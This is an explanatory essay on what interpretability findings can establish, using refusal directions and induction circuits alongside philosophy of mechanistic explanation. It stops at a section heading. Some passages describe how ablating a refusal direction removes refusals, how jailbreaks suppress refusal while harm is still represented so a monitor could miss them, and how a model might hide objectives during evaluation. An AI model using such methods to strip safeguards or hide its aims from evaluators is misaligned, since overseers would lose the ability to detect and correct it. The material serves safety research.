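# When an interpretability finding counts as explaining a model

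## What interpretability research finds and what it is asked to support

Interpretability is the study of how trained neural networks produce their outputs. Engineers design the procedure that trains a network, but nobody writes the computation it learns, so a developer can test and sell a model without knowing how it reaches its answers. Researchers record the numbers inside the network, change some of them, and report what they think its parts do. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025) defines understanding a network as being able to use knowledge of its mechanisms to predict its behaviour, even on arbitrary inputs, or to achieve another practical goal, such as controlling it more precisely.

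Interpretability findings now matter for regulation as well as science. In *Behavioural Assurance Cannot Verify the Safety Claims Governance Now Demands*, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) argue that laws and guidelines from 2019 to early 2026 increasingly call for reviewable evidence that a model has no hidden objectives, and that tests of its outputs cannot supply this evidence. Whether interpretability research can supply it depends on what a finding explains and how much of a safety claim that explanation can support.

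### From text to activations

Most current findings concern transformers, the type of network behind assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude. A transformer language model cuts text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers. Within a layer, attention heads move information between positions in the text, so the vector for "it" can include information about the noun the pronoun refers to. A feed-forward block then transforms the vector at each position separately.

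Both kinds of component add their output to the vector instead of overwriting it. Apart from a rescaling step, the vector leaving a layer is the sum of the vector that entered, the attention output, and the feed-forward output. After the last layer, the model converts the vector at the final position into a score for every possible next token, chooses one, adds it to the text, and repeats the process. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, note that this additive design suits analysis because researchers can write the vector at any depth as a sum of contributions from separate components.

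A model's activations are the numbers it computes while processing an input. Unlike its weights, which training fixes, they change from input to input. Real activation vectors have thousands of entries, but this example uses three. Suppose that, just before the model replies, its average activation is (4, 0, 5) on harmful requests and (1, 0, 1) on harmless ones. The difference is (3, 0, 4), and dividing it by its length, 5, gives the direction (0.6, 0, 0.8). If a new request produces the activation (2, −1, 3), multiplying it by the direction entry by entry and adding the products gives 1.2 + 0 + 2.4 = 3.6, which measures how far the new activation lies along the direction.

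In *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026) used this method to compute refusal directions in three chat models, with 32 prompts that a model should decline and 32 that it should answer.

### Parts and tools

The target behaviour is the model behaviour that a finding is meant to explain. Researchers specify it by choosing a task, a set of inputs and a measure. For refusal, the inputs might be a list of harmful requests, and the measure might be the share of them that the model declines.

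A *feature* is a direction or other pattern in the activations that researchers take to stand for something. For example, they might take the direction (0.6, 0, 0.8) to stand for refusal. They look for directions because single neurons often respond to several unrelated concepts. The word "feature" has no settled meaning. Barez and colleagues reserve it for structures that both predict a concept and affect the behaviour associated with it. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, apply it to any subspace of a model's representations and leave what that subspace means to further evidence. The looser usage has the advantage of letting researchers call something a feature without making a claim about what it does.

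A *circuit* is a subset of a model's components and connections that, according to its discoverers, carries out the target behaviour. The standard small example is a circuit that continues repeated sequences. Given A B C A B, the model should predict C. One attention head copies information about each token into the next position, so the position holding C also contains information about the B before it. At the second B, a head in a later layer uses this information to attend to the position holding C, and raises the score of C as the next token.

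Researchers use two tools to read activations without changing them. A *probe* is a small classifier that they train to predict a property from the activations, such as whether a film review is positive. A *sparse autoencoder* is a second network that learns to rewrite each activation as a combination of a few features from a large dictionary. For example, it might represent one activation as a large amount of a "chemistry" feature plus a small amount of a "question" feature. People or other models label each feature afterwards by inspecting the texts on which it is active.

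Three more tools change activations and watch the output:

- *Ablation* replaces a component's activation with zero, an average or another neutral value. Ablating a direction removes only the part of the activation that lies along it: subtracting 3.6 × (0.6, 0, 0.8) from (2, −1, 3) leaves (−0.16, −1, 0.12), which has no extent along the direction at all.
- *Activation patching* copies a component's activation from one input's run into another's. A researcher might take a layer's activation from "The Colosseum is in", insert it into the run on "The Eiffel Tower is in", and see whether the answer moves from Paris towards Rome.
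- *Steering* adds a direction in order to change behaviour. Adding 5 × (0.6, 0, 0.8) to (2, −1, 3) gives (5, −1, 7), and if the direction works as hoped, the model now declines a request that it would have answered.

The last of these does work for refusal. Joad and colleagues start from Arditi and colleagues (2024), who found a direction in the model. Removing it reduces refusals of harmful requests, and amplifying it makes models refuse harmless ones.

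### Location, content and algorithm

Summing up that result as "researchers have found how models refuse" combines three claims that need different evidence.

The most modest interpretability claims are about location, such as the claim that activations along a particular direction at a particular layer affect whether the model refuses. Such a claim can be true and useful even if nobody knows what those activations mean. An engineer who wants to remove a behaviour may care about little else.

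A claim about content assigns a meaning to the internal state. Researchers found the refusal direction by comparing harmful with harmless requests, so it could represent either the harmfulness of the request or the decision to decline, which go together on most prompts. Zhao and colleagues (2025), whose work *Minionese* (2026) summarises, separated the two by extracting a harmfulness direction at the user's instruction and a refusal direction at the tokens just after it. They found that some jailbreaks (prompts designed to get round a model's safeguards) suppress the refusal while the activations still mark the request as harmful. A monitor that reads the refusal direction would miss those attacks. *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) sets three conditions for calling an activation pattern a representation: it carries information about something,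 the model uses it, and it can misrepresent.

The most ambitious claim concerns the algorithm, the steps the model takes to get from input to output. Sharkey and colleagues cite a small transformer that learned modular addition, the arithmetic of clock faces. The network had learned a method based on Fourier transforms, rather than carrying digits as people might, and researchers understood it only in retrospect. For refusal, one candidate algorithm assesses whether the request would do harm and refuses if it would. Another refuses when it finds certain words. If every harmful prompt in the test set contains those words, the two algorithms give the same answers throughout. They differ only when someone asks for something dangerous without using the words.

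A single explanation can combine these claims. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025) defines a satisfactory mechanistic explanation as one that gives both the algorithm (the "what") and the way the network's activations realise it (the "where"). By that definition, the refusal direction is at most part of an explanation, because it comes with no account of the steps before and after it.

### Association, intervention and counterfactual

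Evidence differs in strength as well as in subject. Joshi and colleagues sort it using computer scientist Judea Pearl's general ladder of causal reasoning, and they use refusal as their worked example.

| Rung | Question | What a positive result supports | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Association | Do certain activations go together with refusal? | An outside classifier can read refusal off this layer | Whether the model represents or computes refusal there |
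| Intervention | Does changing those activations change refusal? | Changing them alters refusal under the tested conditions | Whether this is the only mechanism, and whether the result extends to new jailbreaks |
| Counterfactual | On one particular prompt where a jailbreak succeeded, what change would have produced a refusal? | That change would have produced a refusal on that run | What would happen on other prompts |

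An activation is associated with refusal when the probability of refusal given the activation differs from the overall probability of refusal. This can be true even if the activation has no influence on the output. For example, an early layer might detect violent vocabulary, and that detector might both shift a later activation and trigger refusal by a separate route. A probe on the later activation would then predict refusals well, but changing that activation would not affect whether the model refuses.

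Intervention rules this out, because the experimenter sets the activation instead of waiting for the network to produce it. In Pearl's notation, the experimenter compares p(refusal) with p(refusal | do(activation = some value)). An intervention can show that changing an activation changes the behaviour, but Joad and colleagues show that this may reveal little about the mechanism. They computed separate directions for eleven categories of refusal and non-compliance, including requests that are dangerous, too vague to answer, or beyond the model's abilities. The directions differed markedly, yet adding almost any of them had nearly the same effect of making the model refuse more requests, including harmless ones. From refusal rates under steering alone, the model would seem to have a single mechanism of refusal. The differences appeared in how the model declined, and in what happened when they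 removed a direction instead of adding one.

The counterfactual rung concerns a single case. Answering a counterfactual question takes three steps: inferring the background conditions that produced the actual run, changing the activation, and working out the new output with those conditions held fixed. Joshi and colleagues hold that ordinary patching performs only the second step, so most counterfactual claims in the field are intervention claims worded more strongly. An obvious reply is that anyone with access to a network's weights can rerun the same prompt with one activation changed and everything upstream of it identical, whereas nobody can treat the same patient twice from the same starting point.

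That reply seems right for a claim about raw activations, but it has less force for a claim about a concept. Evaluating the claim "The model would have refused if it had recognised the request as harmful" requires knowing which change to the activations amounts to recognising harm and nothing else, and which other parts of the computation should stay as they were. Joshi and colleagues themselves say it is an open question when patching and counterfactual reasoning coincide in transformers.

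Results from a lower rung do not establish claims on a higher one, but researchers often use language that blurs the difference. About half of the 186 published claims that Joshi and colleagues examined can be read as stronger than their evidence supports. Even evidence from the right rung may not identify a unique explanation, because several explanations may fit the same interventions.

### Presence, absence and prediction

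For safety, it also matters what someone wants to conclude about the model as a whole. A claim of presence is a claim that a given mechanism is at work in the model. One well-tested instance is enough to support it, even if most of the network remains unexplained, and later discoveries elsewhere in the network need not undermine it.

Some practical uses need even less. Sharkey and colleagues point out that current methods may struggle to tell features that merely recognise deception in a text from mechanisms that cause the model to deceive. They add that a monitor that flags both can still help to catch the second. Such a monitor will also raise false alarms, so an alarm is a reason to investigate but does not show that the model deceives.

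A claim of absence is a claim that no such mechanism exists anywhere in the model, so any part left unexplained weakens it. Barez and colleagues give a hypothetical case in which a team analyses 30 per cent of a model's computations and reports that it found no deception circuit. The report may be accurate, but the circuit may still be in the other 70 per cent. Even analysing every computation would not be enough, because a feature with a harmless-looking label can contribute to deception, and the team would have to recognise that it does.

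Sharkey and colleagues discuss "enumerative safety", the hope of showing that a model is safe by listing everything in its network. They think a narrow version is more feasible than a general one. If researchers could identify all the components and found none related to biological weapons, they could conclude that the model probably cannot give instructions for making them. To show that nothing in the model would cause it to misbehave deliberately, researchers would need far better methods for dividing the network into parts and describing them.

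Seth and Sankarapu observe that a model which hides a property during evaluation behaves the same in those tests as a model which never had it. They conclude that claims about the absence of hidden objectives need internal evidence, but concede that interpretability is too immature to support such claims on its own. Developers do use behavioural evidence to argue that a model lacks some properties. Google DeepMind's case that Gemini 2.5 Pro lacks the ability to cause severe harm by scheming rests on proxy tasks, as *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) describes. That claim concerns what the model can do, and was chosen partly because it avoids the harder problem of showing what the model aims at.

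Researchers also want to use interpretability findings to predict what a model will do on inputs that nobody has tried, such as next year's jailbreaks or a long task with unfamiliar tools. Sharkey and colleagues rate this as harder than monitoring, because a prediction must be made before the event. Prediction also requires the mechanism to work the same way outside the tested inputs. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) raises the worry that a search for an algorithm's variables inside a network may find a match that exists only on the narrow range of inputs used for the search. Such a match would fit the existing data but would not help predict the model's behavior on new inputs.

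A prediction also assumes that no other mechanism will take over in the new conditions. When Joad and colleagues removed the direction they had derived from safety refusals, refusals on safety grounds collapsed, but the models still declined a sizeable share of vague or unanswerable requests. A prediction that treated that direction as the whole mechanism of refusal would have been wrong. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) accordingly treats refusal findings as a source of tests, such as whether a safeguard holds up against other attacks or in later versions of a model, and not as proof of the model's overall safety.

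The refusal direction is thus good evidence that something in these models affects refusal, weak evidence about what they will do under a new attack, and almost no evidence that they lack a second mechanism for refusal. What would researchers have to show before this or any other finding could support each of those claims?

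## Mechanistic explanation and the test of mutual manipulability

Philosophers of science worked on a version of this question before anyone asked it about language models. From about 2000, the new mechanists concluded that biologists and neuroscientists explain what they observe largely by describing mechanisms. *A Mechanistic Explanatory Strategy for XAI* (Rabiza, 2026) summarises the accounts that shaped this view. Peter Machamer, Lindley Darden and Carl Craver (2000) describe a mechanism as a set of entities (the parts) and activities (what the parts do), organised so that they produce a behaviour. William Bechtel and Adele Abrahamsen (2005) say the researcher's job is to find the parts, work out what each one does, and show how their arrangement produces the behaviour. Craver's book *Explaining the Brain* (2007) added that a good explanation includes all the parts that matter to the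 behaviour and leaves out the rest.

A mechanism is always a mechanism for some particular behaviour. Craver, Glennan and Povich illustrate this in *Constitutive Relevance & Mutual Manipulability Revisited* (2021) with the roundworm *C. elegans*, which backs away when something touches its head. They point out that there are mechanisms for the things the worm does but not for the worm as such, and that a neuron that matters to one mechanism may be irrelevant to another. Similarly, the question "How does a language model work?" has no mechanistic answer until someone specifies which behaviour to explain.

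### Parts, causes and possible mechanisms

Craver and his co-authors adopt the philosopher Wesley Salmon's distinction between explaining an event by its history and explaining it by its parts. Suppose a model reads A B C A B and predicts C. A historical explanation is that its training text contained many repetitions and training favoured weights that exploited them. A constitutive explanation describes the attention heads that find the earlier B and copy what came after it. Someone could fully understand either the training or the heads without knowing anything about the other.

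Constitutive relevance is the relation between those heads and the behaviour they make up. Most mechanists hold that it is not a kind of causation, because a cause must be distinct from its effect. Craver and colleagues quote David Lewis's example that speaking a sentence does not cause someone to speak the first half of it. Similarly, the later head's copying of C is part of the model's continuing the sequence, not a cause of it.

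An explanation can also describe a mechanism that would produce the behaviour but is not the one that does. A short program that searches backwards for the last B and prints the token that followed it would continue the sequence correctly, but this does not show that a transformer works that way. To distinguish the actual mechanism from merely possible ones, Craver and David Kaplan proposed in 2011 that the variables in an explanatory model must correspond to parts, activities or organisational features of the real mechanism, and that the dependencies between those variables must correspond to causal relations between the parts.

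An experiment on InceptionV1, an image-recognition network, shows how much this requirement adds. As Rabiza recounts, Cammarata and colleagues at OpenAI traced the connections of its curve-detecting neurons back to the input, wrote down the algorithm they thought the neurons carried out, and set the weights of a blank network by hand to carry out the same algorithm. The handmade curve detectors responded to test images much as the trained ones did. Rabiza takes this to show that the algorithm accurately describes the original circuit. But the rebuilt network shows only that the algorithm is sufficient to detect curves, so it is a possible mechanism. The evidence that InceptionV1 actually uses it comes from the connections the researchers traced in the original network.

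### Craver's conditions

Craver proposed a test for constitutive relevance that he modelled on what neuroscientists do in the laboratory. A part's activity is relevant to a system's behaviour if:

1. the part belongs to the system;
2. some intervention on the part's activity changes the system's behaviour;
3. some intervention on the system's behaviour changes the part's activity.

"Intervention" has a strict meaning here, which Craver took from the philosopher James Woodward. If an ideal intervention on one thing affects a second thing at all, it does so only through the first. Moving a barometer's needle by hand is an ideal intervention on the needle with respect to the weather. Lowering the air pressure also moves the needle, but it isn't an ideal intervention because it affects the weather independently of the needle.

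Experiments under condition 2 are called bottom-up, and those under condition 3 top-down. Together they have four possible outcomes:

| Changing the part changes the behaviour | Changing the behaviour changes the part | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | The part is constitutively relevant |
| No | No | The part is irrelevant |
| Yes | No | Undecided |
| No | Yes | Undecided |

In practice Craver did draw conclusions from mixed results. Baumgartner and Casini (2025), in *Constitution, Non-Causal Explanation, and Demarcation*, cite his treatment of blood flow in the brain, which rises when people perform mental tasks. Preventing the rise does not stop people from performing the tasks, so Craver excludes the rise from the mechanism. He also excludes the beating heart from the mechanism for completing words, although people need a beating heart to complete them.

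Both exclusions seem right, but the pattern of results does not justify the first. Either of a person's two kidneys can regulate the concentration of the blood, so removing one usually changes nothing, even though both are parts of the mechanism. The kidney and the blood flow in the brain give the same results, since each is active during the behaviour and the behaviour continues without it. So if an attention head responds to repeated sequences but ablating it has no effect, the head could be a by-product or a part with a backup.

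### Testing the induction circuit

The induction circuit, which continues repeated sequences, is simple enough to test for mutual manipulability. For the target behaviour, the inputs are sequences of random tokens with the pattern A B C A B, which the model cannot have memorised, and the measure is the probability the model gives to C as the next token. The later of the circuit's two heads, called the induction head, relies on the earlier one to find what followed the previous B. Both heads belong to the network, so condition 1 is trivially met.

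The bottom-up test begins with ablation. An experimenter gives the model A B C A B and replaces the induction head's output with its average output on text without repetitions. If the probability of C falls from, say, 0.9 to 0.1, while ablating other heads in the same layer makes little difference, the induction head matters to the behaviour. The experimenter then restores it, ablates the earlier head and records where the induction head attends. If the circuit works as described, the induction head should no longer attend to C. This second step tests how the parts are organised, which Craver's three conditions do not cover.

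The experimenter can also stimulate the part. The sequence P Q R S T contains no repetition, so the induction head has no earlier match to attend to. The experimenter forces the head to attend to R from the last position. If the head copies whatever token it attends to, the probability of R as the next token should rise.

In the top-down test, the experimenter changes the input and leaves the network alone. On A B C A B, the model should predict C and the induction head should attend to C. On D E C A B, which has no earlier B, the head should not attend to C. Without this comparison, a head could pass the ablation test just because the model needs its output for nearly everything, as the body needs the heart.

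Researchers at Anthropic led by Catherine Olsson described these heads in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (2022). They identified the heads by running models on repeated random sequences and checking that the heads attended to the right earlier token and raised its score, which is close to the top-down test. In small models they also removed heads and measured the effect, but their evidence for larger models was correlational. They also proposed that induction heads account for much of in-context learning, a model's ability to use earlier text to predict later text. This is a much broader target behaviour, and passing both tests on random tokens does not show that a head matters when, say, a model picks up a translation task from examples in its prompt.

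Interpretability researchers usually take more care over the bottom-up test than the top-down one, and philosophical descriptions of their work reflect this. Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*, recommend identifying internal components and then demonstrating their causal roles in producing behaviour. Millière and Buckner (2024), in *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models*, describe altering the parts of a supposed mechanism piece by piece to learn what each contributes. Both describe bottom-up experiments. The three conditions for a representation in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* also emphasise the bottom-up test. Two of them require intervening on the activations to remove or insert information, but the third requires only that the activations correlate with the property.

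Researchers often use recordings to choose a component, then test it only by ablation or steering. Joad and colleagues, for example, derived their refusal directions from recordings. A top-down test of such a direction would give the model new requests and record, for each one, whether the model refused and how far its activations lay along the direction.

### The objection to top-down interventions

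*Constitutive relevance, mutual manipulability, and fat-handedness* (Baumgartner and Gebharter, 2016) argues that condition 3 cannot be met. Its example is the mimosa, a plant that folds its leaves when touched. The folding consists of potassium leaving certain cells, pressure falling in those cells, and their tissue collapsing. On Craver's account, touching the plant should count as changing the potassium by intervening on the folding.

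The argument uses two assumptions that most mechanists accept: a behaviour cannot change unless at least one of its parts changes, and wholes and parts do not cause each other. Suppose the touch changes the folding. By the first assumption, it also changes some part, such as the release of potassium. It could do this in three ways:

- The touch changes the folding, which then changes the potassium.
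- The touch changes the potassium, which then changes the folding.
- The touch changes each of them by a separate route.

In the first two cases, a whole and its part would be cause and effect, which the second assumption forbids. In the third, the touch affects the potassium without going through the folding, so it is not an ideal intervention on the folding by Woodward's definition. The same argument applies to any behaviour. If constitutive relevance requires ideal top-down interventions and these are impossible, then no behaviour has any constitutively relevant parts, which is absurd.

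The argument does not apply to bottom-up interventions, because a part can change without the whole changing. Top-down interventions on a network face the same problem. An experimenter who types in A B C A B changes the activations in the first layer, and through them everything that follows. The experimenter cannot switch on "continuing the sequence" first and activate the heads that way. Overwriting the final scores so that C wins would not work either, because the heads would behave as before and the model would not have continued the sequence in any interesting sense.

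Philosophers have tried to resolve the inconsistency by giving up different assumptions. Bert Leuridan accepts that wholes and parts cause each other, which implies that every mechanism contains instantaneous causal loops. Woodward relaxed his definition of an intervention to allow for cases where one variable depends on another non-causally. Baumgartner and Gebharter reply that under the relaxed definition, wholes and parts turn out to be both causally related and not. They remove this contradiction by requiring effects to come later than their causes, but conclude that mutual manipulability alone would then provide no evidence of constitution. Krickel's *Saving the Mutual Manipulability Account of Constitutive Relevance* also tries to defend the account, and traces the charge of inconsistency to Craver's use of a theory of causation to explain a relation that is supposed to be non-causal.

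### Matched experiments

Craver and colleagues respond that the critics have misdescribed top-down experiments. When a researcher taps a worm's head and records a touch-sensitive neuron, the tap sets the starting conditions of a process, the neuron's activity comes partway through, and the worm's reversal is how the process ends. This is an ordinary causal experiment on three successive stages. The researcher does not intervene on the reversal as a whole, so the problem of how to do so never arises.

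They therefore replace mutual manipulability with a set of matched experiments. Three results and a further condition are jointly sufficient for constitutive relevance:

- With the starting conditions in place, inhibiting the part alters or prevents the outcome.
- Stimulating the part produces the outcome.
- When the starting conditions produce the outcome, the part is active.
- The activity in the first two experiments is of the same kind as in the third, and falls in an overlapping range.

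The last condition rules out some tempting mistakes. One is to treat different activities as the same because both are called "activation". A tap might make the neuron fire in oscillating bursts, while a researcher stimulates it with a steady train of 80 pulses a second. Another is to ignore differences in the amount of stimulation. Overstimulating the neuron can kill it, but brushing the worm's head with a hair cannot.

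The matching condition matters for steering. In the previous section's refusal example, the average activation extended 6.4 along the refusal direction on harmful requests and 1.4 on harmless ones. Steering moved an activation from 3.6 to 8.6, and ablation took it to 0. If values on real requests ranged from 1 to 7, both 8.6 and 0 would fall outside that range, so neither experiment would meet the condition. The experiments would show that the direction can affect refusal, but not that it does so at the values the model normally produces.

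On this revised account, a part is constitutively relevant because it lies causally between the start of the process and its end. Baumgartner and Casini, who defend their own rival theory, make several objections. One is that changing the input does not change the behaviour, which is the way the system turns inputs into outputs. To change that in a worm, a researcher would have to rewire its nervous system. The equivalent for a language model is further training rather than another prompt. Baumgartner and Casini conclude that the revised account has turned constitutive explanation into ordinary causal explanation.

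This seems a small loss for interpretability, since someone who wants to know which heads carry the computation from A B C A B to C can accept a causal answer. Their more serious objection is that success in the matched experiments is sufficient for relevance but not necessary, so failure doesn't show that a component is irrelevant. The experiments can therefore support a claim of presence but not a claim of absence.

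Baumgartner and Casini also construct a case in which a part passes every experiment without carrying the signal from start to end. In a network, this part might be a head that responds to repetition only in computer code and influences the prediction only in ordinary prose. A researcher who records the head on code and ablates it on prose would get every result the matched experiments require, even at matching values. Yet the head would not pass information about repetition to the output on any input. Baumgartner and Casini suggest using a standard test for causal routes, which is to hold the background fixed, block the other paths, and see whether changing the input still changes the output. In a network, this means running all the experiments on the same prompts while fixing the activations on other routes.

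The two sides also disagree about parts that never change. The bottom bracket of a bicycle holds the spindle between the pedals. It does not move when someone pedals, so no top-down experiment will detect it, but the bicycle would not move without it. Craver and colleagues count it as part of the mechanism. Baumgartner and Casini answer that a part unaffected by pedalling cannot lie causally between pedalling and moving, and that if every such condition counts, then so do gravity and mild weather. Neural networks have similar parts. Many layers add a fixed set of numbers to their activations whatever the input, and removing those numbers can ruin the output. An ablation study might rank them highly, but it would be odd to cite them as part of how a model continues a sequence.

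### The No De-Coupling theory

Baumgartner and Casini, in *An Abductive Theory of Constitution* (2017), turn the original problem into a definition. If nobody can change a behaviour without also directly changing some of its parts, then that impossibility may be what distinguishes constitution from causation. As their later paper states it, a part is constitutively relevant to a behaviour if and only if it belongs to some set that meets four conditions:

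- **Parthood.** The members of the set are parts of the behaviour in space and time.
- **Coupling.** Every known cause of the behaviour is also a cause of at least one member of the set.
- **Minimality.** No member can be left out without breaking the coupling.
- **No de-coupling.** The coupling survives however many further causes of the behaviour researchers add to the analysis.

Under these conditions both kidneys qualify, possibly in different sets, and the bicycle's bracket does not. Unlike the matched experiments, the theory also gives a criterion for irrelevance. But no single experiment can establish that the proposed parts constitute the behaviour. Researchers must keep looking for a cause that changes the behaviour and bypasses those parts. If a thorough search fails, they infer constitution as the best explanation for not finding one. Baumgartner and Casini acknowledge this, and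 say that irrelevance too can only gain support from a long unsuccessful search.

This search also works well on language models. If researchers propose that two attention heads make up the mechanism for continuing sequences, they can look for prompts on which the model starts or stops continuing sequences while both heads behave as before. Such a prompt would show that another component contributes. This is an efficient way to challenge the claim that an explanation is complete, and repeatedly ablating the two heads on the same prompts cannot replace it.

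The full definition fits networks less well. Nothing can change the model's prediction without changing the vector that leaves the last layer at the final position, as long as the step that converts this vector into scores stays fixed. The vector therefore seems to meet the coupling condition by itself, and minimality then excludes the induction head as redundant. A defender could reply that the behaviour is the whole process from the first token to the prediction, but then researchers would have to specify that process in detail before they could find out which parts belong to it.

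Researchers can carry out only one of the two successors, the matched experiments, in full on a network. *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* notes that they can intervene at any point in a network with arbitrary precision and reproduce every experiment perfectly. A neuroscientist who stimulates a cell may disturb its neighbours, and can never repeat the trial on an identical brain. Interpretability researchers have neither problem, so they have little excuse for omitting the top-down half of the experiments. But the same freedom makes the matching condition easier to violate, because they can set a component to values that no prompt would produce.

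### Treating a network as a mechanism

Several philosophers have argued that the mechanists' approach suits AI. In *Explaining AI Through Mechanistic Interpretability*, Kästner and Crook object to the common practice of explaining a system one decision at a time, because a method that highlights which words or pixels influenced an output does not reveal how the system works as a whole, even when applied to many outputs. They recommend studying trained networks as biologists study organisms, by breaking the behaviour into sub-functions, assigning each to a part, and rebuilding the system from what researchers have learned.

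One example is CLIP, a model that matches images with text. When researchers stuck a paper label reading "phone" on an apple, CLIP classified the apple as a phone. Highlighting the label as the influential part of the image would not explain why CLIP relied on it. The researchers then found neurons that responded both to pictures of a thing and to its written name, which made the mistake easy to understand and to predict in other images. By Craver's standard, the neurons' responses are only the top-down half of the evidence. Researchers would also have to change the neurons to show that they produce the mistake.

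One objection to this programme is that a neural network is not a mechanism. Craver requires a complete mechanistic explanation to specify the relevant parts without gaps, but a network is a mathematical object that computers simulate by multiplying matrices. In most hardware, no physical component corresponds to a given neuron. Rabiza replies that an explanation can omit the hardware and still be a useful sketch of a mechanism, since the same computation can run on many kinds of machine. On this view, a network counts as a mechanism because its components have functions and are organised so that together they carry out the computation.

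That reply is good enough for the tests discussed here. They require parts that an experimenter can change and a behaviour they can measure. An attention head is such a part, whether or not it has a location on a chip. The hardware matters only when it affects the behaviour, for instance when a large model runs on an inadequate processor.

Rabiza also discusses the philosopher Kathleen Creel's doubt that a map of a program's working units explains much when those units are tiny, simple and numerous, as neurons are. Rabiza answers that researchers have found better units than neurons. Bricken and colleagues at Anthropic used sparse autoencoders to split a layer of 512 neurons into more than 4,000 features, and a human evaluator who did not know which were which found the features much easier to interpret than the neurons. This partly answers Creel, but a feature can be easy to interpret without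 being part of the mechanism. Rabiza's stronger evidence is the bottom-up result that activating particular features had predictable effects on the model's output.

A mechanism in the model may also be only part of what produces a product's behaviour. An AI assistant combines a model with a procedure for choosing tokens, and often with search, other software or further models. *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* accepts this limit and builds it into a definition of the field. It defines mechanistic interpretability as the search for explanations with four properties:

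- **Model-level.** They explain the network itself, not the larger system around it.
- **Ontic.** They refer to things that really exist in the network, as opposed to convenient fictions.
- **Causal-mechanistic.** They trace a continuous chain of causes from input to output, instead of citing correlations, purposes or general laws.
- **Falsifiable.** Evidence could show them to be wrong.

The same work distinguishes two ways an explanation can fit a model. Behavioural faithfulness means the explanation gives the same outputs as the model, and explanatory faithfulness means it also matches the steps in between. If an explanation predicts activations s₁, s₂, ... for successive layers, and the model's actual activations are x₁, x₂, ..., the explanation is faithful to the extent that each sᵢ closely matches xᵢ on a given set of inputs.

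Two algorithms can produce the same outputs on a test set through different intermediate steps. Suppose a text ends in B and the task is to predict the next token. One algorithm finds the most recent earlier B and copies the token after it. Another counts every token that has followed B and picks the most frequent. On A B C A B, both predict C. If C followed B twice and then D followed it once, the first predicts D and the second predicts C. In a test set where each sequence repeats only once, their outputs would always match, but examining their intermediate steps could tell them apart.

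This definition's requirement to match every activation would penalise an explanation for leaving out things unrelated to the target behaviour, whereas Craver's standard requires an explanation to leave them out. A close match between predicted and recorded activations is also still a correlation, so it cannot replace interventions. The work describes the aim as matching the model's causal structure, but its formal definition compares only activations. The work also acknowledges that "closely" has no fixed meaning, because researchers choose the level of precision and how to measure it according to what they want to use the explanation for.

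Williams and colleagues give purpose a much larger role in dividing a network into parts. They see no reason to expect a single correct division, just as biologists study ecosystems, organisms, cells and molecules without asking which level is the real one. They would judge a division by how well it supports understanding, prediction and intervention, not by how closely it matches the network's "real" structure. Causal abstraction, a formal method of matching simple algorithms to parts of networks, also allows for several levels of description.

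This is hard to reconcile with the requirement that explanations refer to what really exists in the network, or with Kaplan and Craver's demand that every variable correspond to a real part. The disagreement hardly matters for the induction circuit, because engineers built its attention heads into the architecture. But it matters a great deal for features, which researchers infer from activations and could have defined differently.

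## Whether the features in a network are real or useful descriptions

When researchers report a feature, they usually say what it stands for, and the explanation often depends on that part of the claim. Harding (2023), in *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing*, imagines a language model that wrongly marks "John danced waltzes across the room" as ungrammatical. A researcher might suggest that the model misclassified "waltzes" as a verb. This can be true only if something inside the model stands for parts of speech and stood for the wrong one here.

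Machine-learning researchers often call any activation between input and output a representation. Every network has representations in that sense, so saying that it does explains nothing. The philosophical dispute is about a stronger sense, in which a representation has content, meaning that it is about something and can be wrong.

### Realism, fictions and real patterns

Ramstead, Friston and Hipólito (2020), in *Is the free-energy principle a formal theory of semantics?*, define realism as the belief both that internal representations exist and that scientists do well to posit them. They are writing about brains, but the definition also applies to neural networks.

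The philosopher William Ramsey holds realists to a demanding standard, on which a state must function as a representation and not just respond selectively to something. A tan is a response to sunlight, for example, but it does not represent the weather. A street map meets the standard because a traveller uses the match between its lines and the streets to get around. *Representation in large language models* (Yetman, 2025) quotes Ramsey's complaint that counting every causal intermediary as a representation is "an utterly vacuous outlook".

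Nicholas Shea's *Representation in Cognitive Science* (2018) sets out when a correspondence between a system's internal state and the world counts as representation. The state can correspond to the world by correlation, as smoke does with fire, or by structure, as a map does with a city. Either kind counts if it helps explain how the system performs a task, and if selection or learning has made that performance robust. Shea gives the example of a squirrel that reaches a bird feeder under many different conditions. An explanation that mentions only nerves and muscles would be different for every route, but one that attributes a goal and a sense of space to the squirrel covers them all. For a neural network, training provides the learning history that Shea's account requires.

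Instrumentalists doubt that anyone has explained representational content in physical terms without assuming it from the start. In 2013, Mark Sprevak set out one version of this view, fictionalism, and raised objections to it. Fictionalists keep talking about representations because it is useful, much as an engineer treats a beam as perfectly rigid. But the engineer can explain that the fiction works because real beams bend very little, and a fictionalist needs a similar explanation for representations.

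Frances Egan takes the more moderate view that the mathematical function a system computes explains its success, and the everyday content is an informal gloss that helps people follow the computation. Suppose a model's later layers multiply an activation by the refusal direction (0.6, 0, 0.8), as in the earlier example, and raise the score of a refusal as the result grows. Egan would count this computation as the explanation, and "the model recognises harm" as a gloss on it. But an engineer can use a good gloss to predict which new requests will give a high number, and cannot do this from the arithmetic alone.

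Daniel Dennett's essay *Real Patterns* (1991) takes a position in between. Dennett counts a pattern in data as real if it allows a shorter description than listing the data item by item. Suppose 1,000 binary digits alternate between 0 and 1 except in ten places. Listing them takes 1,000 bits, but stating the rule and the ten exceptions takes little more than 100, since each position needs about 10 bits. By Dennett's criterion, the pattern is real despite its exceptions, and anyone who overlooks it has missed something about the digits. Dennett also allows that two people may find different patterns in the same data, each with its own exceptions, and that there may be no further fact about which of them is right.

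*You Can't Fight in Here! This is BBS!* (Futrell and Mahowald, 2026) applies this idea to grammar. On this account, the structures that linguists describe are real patterns that help explain both brains and language models, even though no theory of syntax exactly matches a model's internal states.

### Harding's conditions and Othello-GPT

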